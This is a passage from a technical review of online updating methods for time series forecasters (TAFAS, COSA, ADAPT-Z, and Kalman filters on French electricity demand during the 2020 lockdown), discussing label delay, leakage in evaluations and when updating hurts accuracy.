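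Proceed's average advantage over other online methods was 10.9 percent when all of them used only labels already available at prediction time. Removing the rescaling and keeping only the ordinary updates raised the error by 4.9 percent for PatchTST and 7.3 percent for iTransformer. These increases are the best measure of what the drift estimate adds.

The split of the data also favours updating. On the transformer data, the model trains on less than five months and then has to run for about a year and a half, by which time most users would have retrained it. *Online Time Series Prediction Using Feature Adjustment* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2025) calls such a short training period unrealistic.

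### Using labels that are only partly complete

One day after a model forecasts the next 96 hours, a quarter of the true values are known. *Battling the Non-stationarity in Time Series Forecasting via Test-time Adaptation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes TAFAS, a method that trains on that quarter instead of waiting for the rest. Test-time adaptation usually works by making a classifier more confident, which has no direct equivalent when a model predicts a number. TAFAS can use ordinary squared error because it has these partial labels.

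The forecasting model itself stays frozen. TAFAS puts one small correction module in front of it and another behind it. For each variable, a module changes a window x into

x + tanh(α) × (Wx + b),

where the matrix W and the offsets b determine the correction, and the gate tanh(α), a number between −1 and 1, controls how much of it to apply. W and b start at zero, so at first the forecasts don't change.

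The method chooses how long to wait by finding the strongest cycle in the lookback window. If that cycle is 24 hours long, the method collects the 25 forecasts made from hour 0 to hour 24. It then trains the modules on the first 24 values of the oldest forecast, together with the latest earlier batch that has all its labels. It then recalculates all 25 forecasts and replaces the values that still lie in the future.

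With iTransformer on ETTh1, TAFAS reduced the squared error from 0.444 to 0.438 at a horizon of 96 steps and from 0.786 to 0.704 at 720. However, these comparisons are uneven because TAFAS can revise a forecast after more data arrives. A forecast made on Monday and revised on Tuesday, with another day of data, is compared with a frozen model's forecast from Monday.

By Tuesday, the forecaster will make a new forecast anyway, with Monday's values in its lookback window. To test whether revising the older forecast is still worthwhile, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, compared the revised forecast with the newest one over the hours that both cover. The newest forecast was generally more accurate, even though it was made without the latest training step, so Monday's values were usually more useful as inputs than as labels.

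Wang and colleagues found a more serious problem in COSA, a related method that updates on each batch's full labels. With a horizon of 96 and 24 forecasts per batch, the labels of one batch run to step 119, and the first forecast of the next batch covers steps 25 to 120. If the update comes before that forecast, the model has already trained on 95 of the 96 values it has to predict. This is the same leak as in the no-delay experiment. They derive the overlap from COSA's formulas but don't measure how much it improved the published scores.

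Their remedy is to train only on batches whose labels are all complete. TAFAS loses little under this rule. The original version did better in 13 of 20 comparisons on ETTh1, but never by more than about 2.5 percent. Zhao and Shen similarly found that adding partly labelled examples to updates that used only fully labelled ones made no significant difference, but took up to 96 times as much time or memory.

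Updating can still help under the stricter rule. Wang and colleagues also propose a correction that adjusts the strength and timing of each cycle in the input and the forecast. With iTransformer and a horizon of 96, it reduced the frozen model's error by 9.5 percent on ETTm1 and 1.8 percent on ETTh1. It needed 2,758 adjustable parameters, compared with 130,382 for TAFAS.

Waiting for a whole batch adds to the delay. With 97 forecasts per batch and a horizon of 96, the last label is complete 192 steps after the batch begins. Accepting each example as soon as its own label is complete would also avoid using future data, and would make examples available up to 96 steps sooner.

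### Correcting the features instead of the parameters

ADAPT-Z, a method by Huang and colleagues, corrects the forecast inside the model. Most neural forecasters consist of an encoder, which turns the lookback window into a list of features z, and a head g, which turns the features into a forecast. Huang and colleagues assume that shifts come from hidden factors, such as the state of the economy, and that the features partly represent these factors. They therefore add a correction δ to the features, so the forecast becomes g(z + δ).

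A small network calculates δ from the current features, which are always up to date, and the average gradient from the latest forecasts with complete labels. This gradient shows how the features should have moved to reduce the errors in those forecasts. As labels arrive, the method keeps training this network and, much more slowly, the model's last layer.

Huang and colleagues trained on 60 percent of each dataset and tested on the last 30 percent. Across 13 datasets, ADAPT-Z reduced the squared error of frozen models by 1.0 to 12.6 percent, with a median of 4.5 percent. These gains are smaller than Proceed's headline figure, but the frozen models started out much better.

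The delayed gradients often contributed only a small part of the improvement. With the forecasting model SOFTS on ETTm1, the error fell from 0.2031 to 0.1857 with both inputs and to 0.1862 without the gradients. On weather data, however, the gradients accounted for over 40 percent of the improvement.

In another test, Huang and colleagues trained the small network and the forecasting model together on the training data and then froze both. The model still received its recent errors as input, in the form of gradients. On road traffic, the error fell from 0.3550 to 0.3224 without any updates, and only slightly further, to 0.3197, with them. Updates helped more on solar power, where the error fell from 0.1237 to 0.1141 with everything frozen and to 0.0885 with updates. Some of the frozen version's gain may come from the extra training, which the original model didn't get. But the result agrees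 with the electricity competition, where a frozen network improved greatly once de Vilmarest and Goude corrected it with its own recent errors.

### French electricity demand in the 2020 lockdown

The benchmark datasets contain mostly gradual changes. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) tested updating on an abrupt change. They work for the electricity company EDF, whose main forecasting tool is the generalised additive model. This model adds up separate smooth effects, here of temperature, time of year and date, along with terms for the type of day and the load one day and one week before.

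They fitted one model for each half-hour of the day on data from January 2012 to August 2019. Without updates, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.39 percent before the lockdown and 4.83 percent in its first month.

To update the model, they froze the shape of each effect and let a Kalman filter adjust its size. This left about ten coefficients per half-hour. For a single coefficient θ whose input is 1, the filter's update is

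new θ = old θ + P/(P + σ²) × (latest error),

where P is the filter's uncertainty about θ and σ² is the variance of the noise. If P is 0.01 and σ² is 1, each error moves θ by about 1 percent of its size. If P is 1, the error moves θ by half of its size.

In a filter built for constant coefficients, the uncertainty P shrinks with every observation and is tiny after years of data. A filter built for drifting coefficients adds a little to P at every step. Obst and colleagues also tried a third version that adds a large amount to P once, at the start of the lockdown, so that the first days of new data count heavily. The table shows average percentage errors.

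| Method | 1 September to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Kalman filter, constant coefficients | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Kalman filter, drifting coefficients | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman filter, drifting coefficients and a break | same as above | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Frozen model with changes copied from Italy | not applicable | 4.11 | 6.09 |

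Daily updates barely improved the filter with constant coefficients in the first month, because a few weeks of lockdown data could not outweigh years of ordinary demand. Updating helped only when the filter also gave less weight to older data.

The version with a break must be given the date of the break. In this case the government announced the lockdown, but Obst and colleagues set the break one day before the official start because behaviour had already changed. They also used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so every method would have had somewhat higher errors in real use.

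A filter cannot learn from a lockdown that has only just begun, so for the first days the researchers used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. They updated an Italian model on the Italian lockdown, measured how its coefficients changed, scaled those changes for the difference in demand, and applied them to the French model. Over the first two days, the adjusted French model had a root mean square error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the filter with a break and 3,005 for the frozen model. By late April the Italian adjustments were making the forecasts worse, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. In the last period, the error was almost twice that of the frozen model.

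A weighted mixture of forecasts did best. The weights depend on each method's recent accuracy, so they shift as conditions change. One member of the mixture treated every day as a Saturday, because demand on lockdown weekdays had come to resemble Saturday demand. On its own, it had an error of 6.09 percent in the first month, worse than the frozen model. But it predicted too little while the others predicted too much, and including it reduced the mixture's error from 3.01 to 2.54 percent. De Vilmarest and Goude used Kalman filters again in their winning entry for the 2021 competition.

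### When updating does harm

If the rule is stable, updating only adds noise. Suppose a model predicts a level, and each new label moves its estimate by a fraction a of the latest error. If the noise has variance σ² and the level takes random steps of variance q, the excess error settles at

aσ²/(2 − a) + q(1 − a)²/(a(2 − a)) + g·q,

where g is now the number of steps between the newest label and the value to be predicted. The first term is noise that the updates absorb, the second is the lag from moving only part of the way, and the third is the effect of the delay, which no choice of a can reduce.

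With σ = 1 and q = 0.0001, the best a is about 0.01, and the first two terms add up to 0.01. A frozen model that started with the exact level takes 100 steps to reach that excess error, so it is better than the updated model until its age exceeds g + 100 steps. With a = 0.1, the updates absorb so much noise that the frozen model stays better until its age exceeds about g + 530 steps. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice, where error rose sharply at the highest learning rate they tried.

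Updating is more likely to harm a forecaster when the horizon is long and deviations fade quickly. In the earlier example of a coefficient that returns to its mean, with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring steps, the latest value predicts the coefficient better than the mean does for only 13 steps. With a horizon of 24, a model that fully adopted the coefficient from its newest complete example would do worse than one that stayed at the mean.

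The benchmark results include such failures. On ETTh2, ordinary updates using only the labels available at the time made the TCN slightly worse than its frozen version at all three horizons. At 48 steps, for example, the error rose from 4.141 to 4.408. On ETTm1 with a horizon of 24, combining PatchTST with an FSNet through OneNet raised the error from 0.549 to 0.681.

Temporary changes cause another kind of harm. A model that adapts to a two-week holiday may have to relearn ordinary demand afterwards, and because its labels arrive H steps late, it will still be training on holiday data after the holiday ends. Zhan and colleagues try to avoid this by keeping a separate forecaster for each regime. Their method selects the one whose typical mean and standard deviation are closest to those of the current window, and updates only that forecaster on the new data. The method can't distinguish regimes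 that share a mean and standard deviation but follow different rules, as in the series whose coefficient flips from 0.8 to −0.8.

Zhang and colleagues instead make small updates in normal times and retrain the model fully only after an alarm. To limit forgetting, they include old examples in the retraining and add noise to make them more like the new data. In tests with delayed labels, the method reduced the squared error of three online models by 22 to 33 percent.

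Anyone unsure whether updating helps can run a frozen copy alongside the updated model and compare the two as labels become complete. The comparison is always at least H steps late, so it can't prevent the first bad forecasts after a harmful update. But running the frozen copy takes few extra resources, and it can replace the updated model if the update turns out to be harmful.
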